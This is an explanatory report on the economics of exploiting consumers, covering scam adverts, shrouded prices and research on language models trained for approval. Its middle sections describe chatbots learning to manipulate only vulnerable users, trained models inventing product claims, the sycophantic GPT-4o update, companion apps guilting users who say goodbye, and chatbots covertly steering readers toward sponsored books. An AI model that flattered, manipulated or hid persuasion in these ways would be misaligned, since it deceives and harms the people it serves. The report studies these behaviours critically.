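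1. Customers know that glossy products exist, but not which ones they are. They become more confident in a product the longer it goes without disappointing them.
2. The platform always charges what the customer thinks the product is worth, so the price rises with the customer's confidence.
3. The platform learns from the records of similar customers which products will look better to this person than they are.
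4. Customers do not realise how much the platform has learned, so they draw no conclusions from what it offers them.

Here is a simplified version with invented numbers. A good language-learning app is worth €10 a month and a bad one is worth nothing. Half of all apps are good, a quarter are bad and dull, and a quarter are bad and glossy, so a new customer values any app at €5 a month. A dull app disappoints by the end of its first month. Two thirds of the apps that survive the month are good, so a new customer values a surviving app at €6.67 a month.

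The platform has two apps. Its data show that one is glossy, and therefore bad, while the other is not glossy and has a two-in-three chance of being good. If the first app it offers disappoints, the platform switches the customer to the other. The table gives average totals over a year, both for gloss that outlasts the year and for gloss that wears off by the end of the second month. In the second case, an app that survives two months must be good, so the customer then pays the full €10.

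| | Platform starts with the glossy app | Platform starts with the other app |
|---|---|---|
| **Gloss outlasts the year** | | |
| Platform's revenue | €78.33 | €77.78 |
| Customer's net benefit | −€78.33 | €2.22 |
| **Gloss wears off in two months** | | |
| Platform's revenue | €74.44 | €80.00 |
| Customer's net benefit | −€7.78 | €0.00 |

If the gloss lasts, the platform starts with the worthless app, because that app is certain not to disappoint during the year. If the gloss wears off quickly, it starts with the other app, because a disappointed customer stops paying. Without the data, the platform would guess and start with each app half the time. So the data help the customer when the gloss wears off quickly and harm the customer when it lasts, while the platform gains either way. Acemoglu and colleagues prove this result for the full model. In this example, the platform costs the customer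 about €80 to earn an extra 55 cents.

More choice can make things worse when gloss lasts. The chance that a platform has at least one glossy app to push is 44% with two apps and 94% with ten.

A lot depends on the fourth step. Acemoglu and colleagues note that if customers understood what the platform knew, they could treat any surprising offer as a trick, and the platform couldn't use its knowledge against them. They also assume that the platform can learn from its data only which products are glossy. Real platforms also have returns and reviews, which should help them find good products. Gloss lasts longer in some markets than in others. Buyers notice within a day that their shoes pinch, but they may never find out that a vitamin pill is useless.

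The paper suggests that new platforms with better data practices might help. But Ali Makhdoumi says in the Fuqua School of Business's *How AI Could Potentially Manipulate Consumers* that competition could make the problem worse, because people join several platforms and each one can exploit the same data.

### What scam adverts earned Meta

A fake investment scheme can look sound for a long time, because investors may see only rising balances until they try to withdraw their money. In November 2025 Reuters began publishing articles based on internal Meta documents about adverts for such schemes. In late 2024 Meta had projected that about 10% of that year's revenue, or $16 billion, would come from adverts for scams and banned goods, including those for illegal casinos and prohibited medical products. It estimated that users saw 15 billion "higher risk" scam adverts a day, which showed clear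 signs of fraud, and that it earned about $7 billion a year from them.

The last two figures together imply that Meta earned about $1.30 per thousand showings. At that price, a fraudster who takes $5,000 from each victim can cover the cost of advertising with one victim for every nearly four million showings.

According to the documents, Meta banned suspicious advertisers only if its software was at least 95% certain of fraud. If 100 advertisers each had a 90% chance of being fraudulent, this rule would spare about 10 honest businesses but let about 90 fraudsters continue. Some of the biggest spenders collected more than 500 strikes without losing their accounts. People who clicked on a scam advert were likely to see more of them, because the system treated the click as a sign of interest.

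From 2024, Meta also made suspected fraudsters pay more to win an auction. In the earlier example, the platform might cut the score of the "Double your money" advert by a quarter, from €24 to €18, so that the bank wins. But if the misleading firm can afford to raise its bid to 80 cents a click, it wins again and pays about 67 cents a click instead of 50. The platform then collects about €27 from it per thousand showings, up from €20. A penalty like this drives out the less profitable scams and charges the rest more. Those that remain will often be the ones that take most from their victims. Andy Stone, a Meta spokesman, said the aim was to reduce scam advertising, and that tests had shown fewer scam reports and slightly lower advertising revenue overall.

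Meta weighed the benefits of stronger measures against scam adverts against their cost. According to one document from early 2025, the team vetting advertisers could not take actions that would cost Meta more than 0.15% of its total revenue. Meta estimated that checking every advertiser's identity would cost about $2 billion, plus up to 4.8% of its revenue lost from blocked adverts. When Taiwan threatened a fine of $180,000 for each unverified scam advert, Meta calculated that the fines would exceed its profits there, and it complied. Its software then showed many of the blocked adverts to people in other countries.

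Stone said the documents gave "a selective view", that the 10% estimate was "rough and overly-inclusive" because it counted many legitimate adverts, and that the true figure was lower, though he declined to provide it. He also said that the 0.15% was not a hard limit, that user reports of scam adverts had fallen by 58% in 18 months, and that Meta had removed more than 134 million pieces of scam advertising in 2025. The documents partly support Meta's account, since they include targets for cutting the share of revenue from scams and banned goods to 7.3% by the end of 2025 and 6% by the end of 2026. The fall in user reports is weaker evidence, because people who are still being fooled don't report the adverts.

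Meta faces several lawsuits over scam adverts. *Meta sued over crypto fraud* (Kitson, 2026) reports that three Americans who said they had lost money to crypto scams filed a class action in September 2026, alleging that Meta had helped to create, place and target the adverts. Rhode Island made similar allegations in October and became the first US state to sue over them (Washenko, 2026, *Rhode Island sues Meta over its approach to scam ads*). In a separate case, Meta argues that it is protected by Section 230, the American law that shields websites from liability for what others post. The Consumer Federation of America disputes this, according to MediaPost's *Consumer Federation Battles Meta Over Scam Ads* (2026).

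On 3 December 2026 the European Commission announced a preliminary finding that Meta had broken the EU's Digital Services Act by failing to protect users from scam adverts. The Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026) says that millions of such adverts had appeared billions of times in the EU, and that the risk had stayed largely unchanged through four annual assessments by Meta. The Commission wants Meta to verify advertisers, among other changes. Meta "firmly" rejected the findings, according to an Associated Press report cited in Bot Mutiny's *EU Says Meta Failed to Stop Scam Ads on Facebook, Instagram* (2026), and can still contest them before a final decision.

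According to its internal documents, Meta expected fines of up to $1 billion, less than it earned in two months from the riskiest scam adverts. The European Commission can fine a company up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover, which would be about $9.9 billion on Meta's 2024 revenue of $164.5 billion.

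## What happens when language models are trained to win customers and approval?

A language model that writes adverts can also learn from people's reactions to them. The shop with 100 web pages could only pick the best page it had, but a company that trains a model on its winning texts changes how the model writes. Later texts will then contain more of whatever helped the earlier ones win, whether that was a clearer description or an invented detail. Developers also train chatbots partly on users' ratings, which can reward flattery in the same way.

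### Training a model on its own winning texts

El and Zou, in *Moloch's Bargain* (October 2025), gave two small language models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, three kinds of writing to do: sales pitches for products on Amazon, campaign statements for candidates for the US Congress, and social media posts about news articles. The instructions told the models to stay true to the facts they received. Training had three steps:

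1. The model wrote two texts about the same product, candidate or article.
2. Another model, GPT-4o-mini, played 20 characters in turn. Each character commented on the two texts and chose one. The characters came from films, and included Dorothy from *The Wizard of Oz*.
3. El and Zou trained the model to write more like the text that most characters had chosen.

They tried two training methods. Rejection fine-tuning throws away the losing text and all the comments, and minimises

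loss = −log P(winning text | source)

where P is the probability the model gives to the winning text when it sees the product description or other source. Text feedback also trains the model to predict what the characters thought:

loss = −log P(winning text | source) − Σ log P(comment | source, both texts)

with the sum taken over all 20 comments. A comment that praises the battery life and complains about the tone tells the model more than a bare vote does.

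GPT-4o, a larger model, then checked texts covering 1,024 new items per task for signs of harm. All figures in the table are percentages. The win rate is how often the simulated audience preferred the model's texts to those of its untrained version, so 50 means the audience chose each equally often.

| | Qwen, untrained | Qwen, winners only | Qwen, winners and comments | Llama, untrained | Llama, winners only | Llama, winners and comments |
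|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Sales: win rate** | 50 | 50.1 | 50.5 | 50 | 56.3 | 55.9 |
| Misleading pitches | 0.91 | 1.43 | 1.27 | 2.28 | 2.41 | 2.60 |
| **Elections: win rate** | 50 | 52.4 | 53.0 | 50 | 54.2 | 54.9 |
| Populist language | 26.69 | 30.01 | 29.87 | 23.02 | 24.45 | 24.97 |
| "Disinformation" | 5.70 | 6.97 | 7.23 | 5.08 | 6.41 | 6.41 |
| **Social media: win rate** | 50 | 55.4 | 57.5 | 50 | 52.8 | 52.4 |
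| "Disinformation" | 1.66 | 3.97 | 4.79 | 7.78 | 6.64 | 5.53 |
| Encouraging unsafe acts | 1.60 | 1.69 | 1.86 | 0.98 | 1.24 | 1.37 |

Most of the harms rose along with the win rates. In one example, the untrained model described a watch case without mentioning its material, while a trained one praised its "soft and flexible silicone", a detail that was not in the product description.

### How big is a 14% rise in deception?

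In their summary, El and Zou report a 6.3% gain in sales alongside a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing. The 14% is a relative increase, from 2.28% of pitches to 2.60%, or about three more misleading pitches in every thousand. It is also fragile, because it comes entirely from the first of three runs of the check. The percentages they give for each run work out at 18, 26 and 26 misleading pitches for the untrained model and 28, 26 and 26 for the trained one.

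GPT-4o's labels may not be accurate enough to measure something this rare. El and Zou compared its labels for misleading pitches with human labels on 20 examples, and the two agreed on 18. But 20 examples are too few to estimate how often GPT-4o flags an honest pitch. If it flagged 1% of honest pitches, roughly 40% of the pitches it flagged would be honest.

Some of the headline figures presented together also come from different models or training methods. The 6.3% gain in sales comes from Llama trained on winners only, whose misleading pitches rose by 5.7%. The 14.0% rise in misleading pitches comes from Llama trained on winners and comments. For elections, the summary combines Llama's 4.9% gain in votes with rises of 22.3% in disinformation and 12.5% in populism. Those rises come from Qwen, which gained only 2.4%. Matching the figures correctly can make the results look worse, since the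 version of Llama that gained 4.9% had a 26.2% rise in disinformation. El and Zou presented the same headline figures at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026.

The social media figures do match. Qwen's engagement rose by 7.5% and its disinformation rose by 188.6%, from 1.66% of posts to 4.79%. The summary leaves out that Llama's disinformation fell, by 15% under one method and 29% under the other, while its posts became more popular.

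"Disinformation" here means any number or quantitative claim that does not appear in the source. This definition would include a post reporting 80 deaths from a bombing when the article had "at least 78", but it would also include a harmless estimate and miss a false claim without a number. The populism check looked for charged phrases such as "take back" and "the system is broken", which many human politicians also use.

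El and Zou repeated all their experiments with an audience defined only by age, sex, education, income and whether they lived in a city. Populism and misleading pitches rose again, by 19% and 18% on average, but election disinformation did not change on average and encouragement of unsafe acts fell slightly. The best evidence of deceptive selling comes from this repeat, in which the share of Llama's pitches that were misleading rose from 2.44% to 3.58% after training on winners and comments. Every run of the trained model gave a higher share than any run of the untrained one.

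### Did the false claims win the customers?

El and Zou also showed people 49 pairs of product descriptions, one written by the original Llama and the other by Llama trained on winners and comments. Participants said which description would make them more likely to buy the product, but spent no money. They chose the trained model's description 520 times out of 925 (56.2%), almost the same as its win rate with the simulated audience. The significance test (p = 0.00016) treats the 925 choices as independent, but they came from 38 people judging the same 49 products, so it overstates the certainty of the result.

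This is good evidence that a model trained on a simulated audience can learn to appeal to real people, but poor evidence that deception increases sales. At a rate of 2.6%, only one or two of the 49 trained descriptions would have been misleading, so nearly all of the preference must have come from descriptions that GPT-4o would have judged honest.

The simulated results support the same conclusion. Training raised the share of Llama's pitches that were misleading by 0.32 percentage points. Unless GPT-4o missed most of the deception, this increase explains at most 0.32 points of Llama's 5.9-point gain, even if every extra misleading pitch turned a certain loss into a certain win. Qwen's pitches also became more misleading, but they didn't sell noticeably better.

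So the false claims look more like a by-product of training than a requirement for success. El and Zou did not test this by training another model on randomly chosen texts instead of winners. If that model had also started inventing details, the cause would be the training itself and not the competition for customers. Their experiment does show that trained models made more unsupported claims even when instructed to stay truthful, and a company tracking only its win rate would not have noticed the increase.

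### Learning which users to manipulate

A chatbot can also learn to treat users differently. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams and Carroll (2024) used reinforcement learning to train chatbots on the reactions of simulated users, as a company might do with thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The chatbots reliably learned to manipulate and deceive users to get good ratings. Even when only 2% of users were vulnerable, the chatbots learned to identify and manipulate them while behaving properly with everyone else.

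An example with invented numbers shows why training would lead there. Suppose all users approve of an honest reply 70% of the time. A vulnerable 2% of users approve of a manipulative reply 95% of the time, while the other users approve of it only 30% of the time.

- honest with everyone: 70% approval
- manipulative with everyone: 0.98 × 30% + 0.02 × 95% ≈ 31%
- manipulative only with the vulnerable: 0.98 × 70% + 0.02 × 95% = 70.5%

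The last policy scores highest by half a percentage point, which is enough for an algorithm that keeps moving towards higher scores to favour it. It is also hard to detect, because someone who read 20 random conversations would have a two-in-three chance of seeing nothing wrong.

Williams and Carroll simulated their users and built the vulnerability into them. A chatbot with real users would have to work out from a conversation who was susceptible, and many vulnerable people would not reward bad advice.

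### The update that flattered everyone

In April 2025 OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, released an update to its GPT-4o model that turned out to be sycophantic, meaning it agreed with and flattered users at the expense of accuracy. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes in unusual detail how this happened.

OpenAI trains its chatbots with several reward signals, such as whether a response is correct, helpful, safe and liked by users. The April update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the main signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

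The weights matter here much as they do in a social media feed. Suppose a user asks whether to put their savings into a bad business idea, and the model can give an honest reply or a flattering one. The scores are invented.

| | Main signal | User rating | Total if ratings count 30% | Total if ratings count 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest reply | 0.80 | 0.70 | **0.770** | 0.750 |
| Flattering reply | 0.60 | 0.95 | 0.705 | **0.775** |

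Training favours honesty until the ratings count for more than about 44% of the total, and flattery after that.

Before release, the update looked good in OpenAI's standard evaluations, and the small group of users who tried it in an A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy at that stage. It trusted the users' reactions over the testers' doubts and launched the update.

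The update reached all users on Friday 25 April. By Sunday OpenAI could see something was wrong, so it changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday. In its first explanation, which Willison quotes in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, the company admitted that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". The update contradicted OpenAI's published rules for how its models should behave. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Fortune (2025) it was concerning that the company had released a model whose goals differed so clearly from the ones it intended.

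This episode is evidence both for and against the pessimistic view. VentureBeat (2025) reports that the rollback followed widespread complaints that the model flattered users excessively, including by supporting delusions and destructive ideas. People may enjoy one flattering answer and still dislike a product that flatters them all day. They could also compare answers online, and praise means little once they see that everyone gets it. Neither effect would show up clearly in a short A/B test, where each person sees only their own conversations.

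OpenAI promised to test for sycophancy before each launch, let problems with a model's behaviour block a launch even when A/B tests looked good, and sometimes offer new models to volunteers first. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* adds that it would refine its training and instructions to steer the model away from flattery. With 500 million people using ChatGPT each week at the time, the company had a lot to lose from a product that people mocked. But users complained because this version was absurdly flattering, and mild flattery is harder to notice.

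### What flattery does to people's judgement

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, tested 11 widely used models, including the version of GPT-4o available before the notorious update. When people asked for personal advice or described what they had done, the models endorsed their actions 49% more often than human advisers did. The researchers also tested the models on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum, all by writers whom readers had judged to be in the wrong. The models sided with the writer 51% of the time.

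The second figure is a little unfair to the models because readers had condemned the writer in every post, so any model that disagreed with them had to side with the writer. Posts where readers had supported the writer would have shown whether the models were flattering people or just disagreed with Reddit. The tests also date from March to August 2025, and today's models may behave differently.

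Three experiments with 2,405 Americans measured the effects on users. In two of them, people imagined being the person Reddit readers had blamed for a conflict, and read a reply that either supported or criticised them. In the third, 800 people discussed a real conflict of their own with a chatbot for eight rounds. On a seven-point scale, those who talked to the sycophantic chatbot were about one point more convinced that they were in the right, and about half a point less willing to apologise or make amends. In letters to the other person, 50% of those who had received flattering advice apologised or admitted fault, compared with 75% of the others.

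People also rated the sycophantic replies 9% to 15% higher for quality, trusted the chatbot more and said they were 13% more likely to use it again for similar questions. Many called it objective or fair. A company that trained on any of these ratings would push its chatbot towards sycophancy.

However, these comparisons had no neutral chatbot. In an earlier version of the paper, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) say they told one chatbot to treat the user's actions as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable" and the other to treat them as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable". The second chatbot was therefore harsher than an honest friend would be. This harshness may explain some of the difference in people's judgements, and unsurprisingly, people preferred to return to the first chatbot. Cheng and colleagues tried neutral replies, but found that people often read them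 as approval.

In the live conversations, nobody knew who was at fault, so some people may have been right not to apologise. The experiments with imagined conflicts are better evidence of harm to judgement, since there was at least a consensus about who was wrong. Participants also only said they would return, and the protests against GPT-4o show that people can change their minds about a flattering model.

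Telling people that a reply came from an AI made them trust it less but did not reduce its effect on their judgement. A friendlier tone did not change their judgement either. So the influence came from the chatbot agreeing with people, and a chatbot that sounded cold could still mislead them by doing so.

### Companions that won't say goodbye

Companion apps offer chatbots as friends or romantic partners, and make money from subscriptions, extra features and adverts. Many users say goodbye before leaving, which signals that the app is about to lose their attention. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) had GPT-4o chat with six apps, say goodbye after four exchanges, and record the reply. They did this 200 times per app.

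Across five of the apps, 37.4% of the replies used emotional manipulation, such as making the user feel guilty or ignoring the goodbye. The rates were 59% for PolyBuzz, 57% for Talkie, 31% for Replika, 26.5% for Character.ai and 13.5% for Chai. The sixth app, Flourish, focuses on mental wellbeing and belongs to a public benefit corporation, a company with a stated social purpose. None of its replies were manipulative, so the technology can be used without this behaviour. We can't tell from the audit whether anyone at the other companies planned the manipulative replies. Some apps let users create the characters, so a character may act possessive because someone wrote it that way.

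De Freitas and colleagues then tested the tactics on 1,161 people, who talked to a chatbot for 15 minutes, said goodbye and were free to leave. In another experiment, 1,137 people read a short exchange that ended with one of the same replies and rated how likely they would be to stop using the app, from 0 to 100. (The plain goodbye was worded differently there.)

| Chatbot's reply to the goodbye | Further messages from the user | Further seconds | Intention to quit the app |
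|---|---|---|---|
| A plain goodbye | 0.23 | 16 | 46 |
| Has "one more thing" to say | 3.60 | 98 | 43 |
| Grabs the user's arm | 1.59 | 63 | 74 |
| Demands an answer | 1.46 | 55 | 60 |
| "You're leaving already?" | 0.98 | 43 | 48 |
| "I exist solely for you" | 0.93 | 42 | 70 |

All five tactics kept people talking. De Freitas and colleagues found that curiosity and anger explained this better than enjoyment did. They read 250 conversations that continued after a manipulative reply, and 75.4% of the users repeated that they wanted to leave. Many stayed just long enough to be polite, such as the person who, after being grabbed by the arm, offered to talk again after eight in the evening. An app that measured engagement by counting messages would have counted all of these replies.

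The last column shows that some manipulation backfires, since clinging to users or grabbing them made them much more likely to want to quit. But hinting at one more thing to say was the most effective tactic, and it did not make users any more likely to want to quit. Mild dark patterns had the same advantage in Luguri and Strahilevitz's experiment. A company that tracked both time spent and cancellations would probably drop the clinging and grabbing but keep the hints.

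The harm in these experiments was small, at most about 80 seconds of someone's time. It might be greater for a lonely person who says goodbye to the same companion every night, but nobody in the experiments talked to the chatbot for more than 15 minutes. In a further experiment with 1,160 people, the teasing worked as well after five minutes of conversation as after 15, so it doesn't seem to depend on a bond.

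### A chatbot as a shop assistant

A chatbot that recommends products could favour those whose sellers pay it to. Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, asked 2,012 American e-book readers to choose a book from a catalogue of about 5,500. Participants expected to receive the book they chose. The system made one in five of the books it showed "sponsored", chosen at random. Some participants used a search engine, while others talked to a chatbot running on one of five leading models of early 2026.

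Participants later said whether they had noticed any bias and which books it had favoured. The last column shows what share of the books they named were actually sponsored, averaged across participants, with anyone who noticed no bias counted as zero.

| | Chose a sponsored book | Detected the promotion |
|---|---|---|
| Search engine, sponsored books first | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot, sponsored books first, neutral descriptions | 26.8% | 3.6% |
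| Chatbot with instructions to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot with instructions to persuade and hide it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

If people had chosen at random, about 20% of their choices would have been sponsored. Compared with the search engine, a chatbot made little difference by itself, but one told to persuade nearly tripled the share of sponsored choices. The difference between the labelled and unlabelled versions could be due to chance. The five models did not differ significantly.

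The chatbots seldom lied. They fabricated claims only 3 percentage points more often about sponsored books than about others. For sponsored books, they used more enthusiastic language, tailored their descriptions to the reader, and wrote 67 more words on average. They also added caveats to the alternatives or described them in a dull sentence or two. Conversations with more of these caveats and dull descriptions were the most likely to end with the reader choosing a sponsored book, though Salvi and colleagues warn that this is only a correlation.

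This will reassure anyone who thinks AI persuades mainly by lying, and other evidence points the same way. Salvi and colleagues cite research in which chatbots persuaded mainly by offering analysis and evidence, and other work in which language models argued effectively for vaccination and against conspiracy theories. But a shop assistant can mislead a customer with true statements by mentioning the faults of only the books that don't pay. Checking each of a chatbot's sentences for accuracy would not reveal this kind of bias, because it lies in which facts the chatbot emphasises.

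It's less clear that the readers suffered. Salvi and colleagues offered them $1 in place of their book, and those steered by the chatbot kept the book about as often as those who had used the search engine. In the groups that had faced persuasion, the share who kept their book fell by about 5 percentage points, from a little over a third, after readers learned which books had been sponsored, so most of those who had kept it still wanted it.

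This is real evidence against calling the steering exploitation, at least for novels, but it is limited. Roughly two thirds of people in every group preferred the dollar to a book that cost $7.40 on average, so they evidently didn't care much which book they got. That would make them easy to steer, and being steered would do them little harm. The sponsored books were also no worse than the rest, because the system had picked them at random. A real seller would often pay to promote whatever earned it the most, and a buyer would lose far more money on a bad loan or insurance policy than on a dull novel.

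### Adverts in ChatGPT

OpenAI began showing adverts to some American users on 9 February 2026. According to OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026), adults on the free plan and the cheaper "Go" plan see them in a labelled box separate from the answer. The company matches adverts to the conversation, past chats and earlier reactions to adverts. It said that it would not show them near topics such as health and politics during the test, or to users it believed to be under 18. It also said that advertisers see total views and clicks but not conversations, and that the adverts "do not influence the answers". In January, MediaPost's *Ads Are Coming To, Well, Me With Strict Guardrails, Search-Like Format* described plans that also ruled out optimising for engagement.

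OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026) reports that advertising in ChatGPT reached an annual rate of $1 billion in under 200 days. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries* reports that by 21 October over 100,000 advertisers had used the service and it was available in 89 countries. It puts ChatGPT's audience at more than 1.2 billion people a week. The $1 billion is still less than a dollar a year per weekly user, and only about 0.6% of Meta's 2024 revenue.

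ChatGPT's advertising system has also become more sophisticated. *OpenAI Details How ChatGPT's LLM Ad Stack Selects And Serves Ads* (Osmundson, 2026) describes a language model that infers what a user wants from several consecutive messages, then runs an auction for the advertising space. *Building advertising for the way people use AI* (OpenAI, 2026) announced a more visual format for adverts and better tools for measuring their results.

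As OpenAI describes them, these adverts are much more like Salvi and colleagues' neutral chatbot, which had little effect on what people chose, than the one that tried to persuade people. OpenAI's most important commitment is therefore to keep adverts separate from answers. A company that abandoned this separation could sell far more effective promotion, but it would risk losing people's trust, which matters more to a general assistant with a billion users than to a shop that sells a customer one book.

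In March OpenAI reported that the adverts had not affected its measures of consumer trust. But in Salvi and colleagues' experiment, fewer than a quarter of the people whom the chatbot tried to persuade without a warning noticed any bias, and users of every chatbot version were more satisfied than those who used the search engine. Trust surveys would therefore look much the same whether a chatbot's answers were independent of the adverts or quietly steering people. To tell the difference, an outsider would need to see the system's instructions and logs, or compare its answers about sponsored and unsponsored products.

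## Why does a rival not win customers by telling them the truth?

When a firm profits from its customers' mistakes, it seems that a rival could win those customers by explaining the trick and offering a plain price. Carl Shapiro made this argument in 1995 about equipment that is cheap to buy but expensive to maintain. A manufacturer could charge more for the machine and less for parts and service, and tell buyers that the total was no higher than elsewhere. Fairly priced parts would reduce waste, and the manufacturer could keep part of the saving as profit.

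A second argument is that hiding a charge would put customers off even if no rival told them about it. Buyers who think carefully would treat a missing price as a bad sign, because a firm with a low price would have advertised it.

### The curse of debiasing

Gabaix and Laibson (2005), in *Shrouded Attributes, Consumer Myopia, and Information Suppression in Competitive Markets*, agree that firms would reveal their prices if every buyer reasoned this way. But naive buyers overlook a charge unless somebody points it out, while sophisticated buyers expect it. If enough buyers are naive, firms can continue to shroud prices (hide them or play them down) even with many competitors and free advertising.

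Their main example is a hotel. Suppose a room costs $100 to supply. Guests can also run up charges for extras such as parking and phone calls, which cost the hotel nothing to provide. The hotel prices these extras at $30, the most guests will put up with. Guests can avoid them by planning ahead, but this takes effort worth $10. Half the guests are naive.

Hotels compete for guests until they make no profit. Each guest brings in the room price plus an average of $15 (half of $30), so the room price falls to $85.

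| | Paid to the hotel | Effort | Total cost to the guest | Hotel's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive guest | $115 | $0 | $115 | $15 |
| Sophisticated guest | $85 | $10 | $95 | −$15 |
| Guest at an honest hotel | $100 | $0 | $100 | $0 |

An honest hotel that includes the extras must charge $100. Suppose it advertises, at no cost, that its rivals overcharge for parking. A naive guest at a rival hotel who sees the advert can move to the honest hotel for $100, or stay where she is and avoid the extras, at a total cost of $95. She stays, so the advert saves her $20 but gains the honest hotel nothing. The rival had no reason to educate her either, because doing so would turn a profitable guest into an unprofitable one.

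Gabaix and Laibson call this the curse of debiasing. Debiasing means teaching people enough that they stop making an error, and here it makes them less profitable to every firm. The exploiting hotel would like to turn sophisticated guests away, but it can't tell them from naive ones when they book.

The result depends on how many guests are naive. If their share is *n*, then

room price = 100 − 30n

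cost to a sophisticated guest = 100 − 30n + 10

The second figure is below $100 only if 30n > 10, so shrouding survives only when the naive share exceeds 10/30, or one third. If only 20% of guests were naive, the room price would be $94 and a sophisticated guest would bear $104, so an honest hotel charging $100 could win her. Gabaix and Laibson show that hotels would then openly price the room at $90 and the extras at $10, and everyone would pay $100 in total.

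In general, telling the truth fails to win customers if the share of naive customers exceeds the cost of avoiding the charge divided by the charge itself. An honest firm therefore has more difficulty when the charge is easy to avoid, because sophisticated customers can get the low room price at little extra cost. Naive buyers are probably common enough in some markets. Gabaix and Laibson cite a finding that only 3% of printer owners said they had known the cost of printing when they bought the machine, and a British survey in which about half of respondents did not know what their own bank charged.

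Sometimes no customer can avoid the charge. In the model, firms can still keep it hidden, but competition then cuts the room price by the full $30, to $70. Everyone pays $100 in total, so the hidden charge does little harm to anyone who was willing to pay that much for the room.

### If it pays, somebody will do it

The economists George Akerlof and Robert Shiller argue more broadly in *Phishing for Phools* that if people have a weakness that someone can profit from, sooner or later someone will. Naked Capitalism's *Angling for Dollars* (2015) quotes their comparison with supermarket queues. Shoppers keep joining the shortest queue, so no queue stays much shorter than the others. Businesses likewise look for unusual profits, so few opportunities stay open for long. Akerlof and Shiller call the result a phishing equilibrium.

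The Conversation's *The dark side of free markets* illustrates the argument with the sweets beside a supermarket till. The manager may dislike tempting children, but supermarkets earn such thin margins that she has almost no choice. The book also argues that if the founders of the cinnamon-roll chain Cinnabon hadn't had their idea, somebody else would have had a similar one. Replacing an unscrupulous manager would therefore change very little.

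Akerlof and Shiller don't say how to predict which weaknesses firms will exploit, or how deeply, though they allow for limits, including law, public protest and what they call individual heroes. Econlib's *Phools and Their Money* objects that they make the phishing equilibrium sound pervasive and unavoidable, and compares it to the crude email adverts of the mid-1990s, before spam filters became effective. Spam must have been profitable, but so was making email usable. A weakness creates an opportunity for firms that protect people as well as for those that exploit them. Gabaix and Laibson show when firms can't make money by protecting people.

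### When silence pays better than honesty

In the hotel example, hotels compete by cutting room prices, which returns the hidden revenue to guests. In some markets, the advertised price can't fall far enough for this to happen. For example, American law stops investment funds from offering discounts to new investors. A credit card company that paid people to take its card would attract many who took the money and never used the card. *Inferior Products and Profitable Deception* (Heidhues, Kőszegi and Murooka, 2017) models markets with such a price floor and a hidden charge that buyers can't avoid. In these markets, deception can stay profitable despite competition.

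Suppose a product costs $100 to supply, firms can't advertise it for less than $90, and each firm adds a hidden charge of $30. Buyers pay $120 in total, and firms earn $20 on each sale. A firm could instead reveal everyone's hidden charges. Buyers would then refuse to pay more than the product is worth to them, but the honest firm could charge exactly that amount and capture the whole market.

The table shows one firm's profit, averaged over all the buyers in the market. The firms share the market equally if they all stay silent.

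| Product's worth to a buyer | Silent, 3 firms | Silent, 5 firms | Tells the truth |
|---|---|---|---|
| $105 | $6.67 | $4 | $5 |
| $95 | $6.67 | $4 | −$5 |

With three firms, each prefers to keep its third of a deceptive market, but with five, each share is small enough that one firm would rather tell the truth and win every customer. Shapiro's argument works with five firms because the product is worth more than it costs and there are enough competitors.

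No firm can profit by telling the truth about the $95 product, because buyers who understood the price would pay at most $95 for something that costs $100 to make. Adding competitors doesn't change this, and neither do sophisticated buyers, who stay away from the product. Heidhues and colleagues conclude that deception is most secure for the worst products.

A good alternative can even protect a bad product. If a fund manager explained how much its fees reduced returns, investors might move to a cheap index fund, on which the manager earns almost nothing. In the model, sophisticated investors choose the cheap fund, naive investors choose the expensive one, and firms spend part of their profits promoting the expensive fund. A specialist in cheap funds, such as Vanguard, has some reason to educate people if it earns slightly more per investor than its rivals, but not enough to educate everyone.

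If buyers don't know about an extra they would happily pay for, a firm will gladly tell them, because that makes its product more attractive. So competition can inform buyers well about useful features but poorly about charges.

### Depth and reach

These models fix the number of naive buyers in advance, but people may be more careful when carelessness costs them more. *The Depth and Reach of Exploitation* (Balzer and Young, September 2026) lets buyers choose to become sophisticated, for example by spending time or effort, or by paying for advice.

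One of their examples is a loan with low minimum repayments and the option to repay early. Naive borrowers expect to repay early but give in to temptation and pay the minimum. Sophisticated borrowers foresee this and choose a loan with fixed repayments. The depth of exploitation, *x*, is how much worse off a naive borrower ends up than a sophisticated one. The reach of exploitation is the share of borrowers who stay naive.

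A borrower becomes sophisticated if doing so costs less than *x*. The more a lender takes from each naive borrower, the fewer naive borrowers it has. Let F(x) be the share whose cost is below *x*, and L(x) the value that the lender destroys by distorting the loan to exploit people. A monopolist, meaning the only lender in the market, chooses the depth that maximises

[1 − F(x)] × [x − L(x)]

which is the number of naive borrowers times the extra profit on each.

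Suppose for simplicity that checking costs are spread evenly from $0 to $10, and that the extra profit on each naive borrower is proportional to the depth *x*. The monopolist then maximises x × (1 − x/10). A depth of $2 leaves 80% of borrowers naive and gives 1.6, and a depth of $8 leaves 20% naive and gives the same. The best choice is $5, which leaves half of them naive and gives 2.5. If nobody could learn, the monopolist would take as much as possible from each naive borrower, say $10. Careful borrowers therefore protect careless ones, because the lender takes less to avoid making more borrowers careful.

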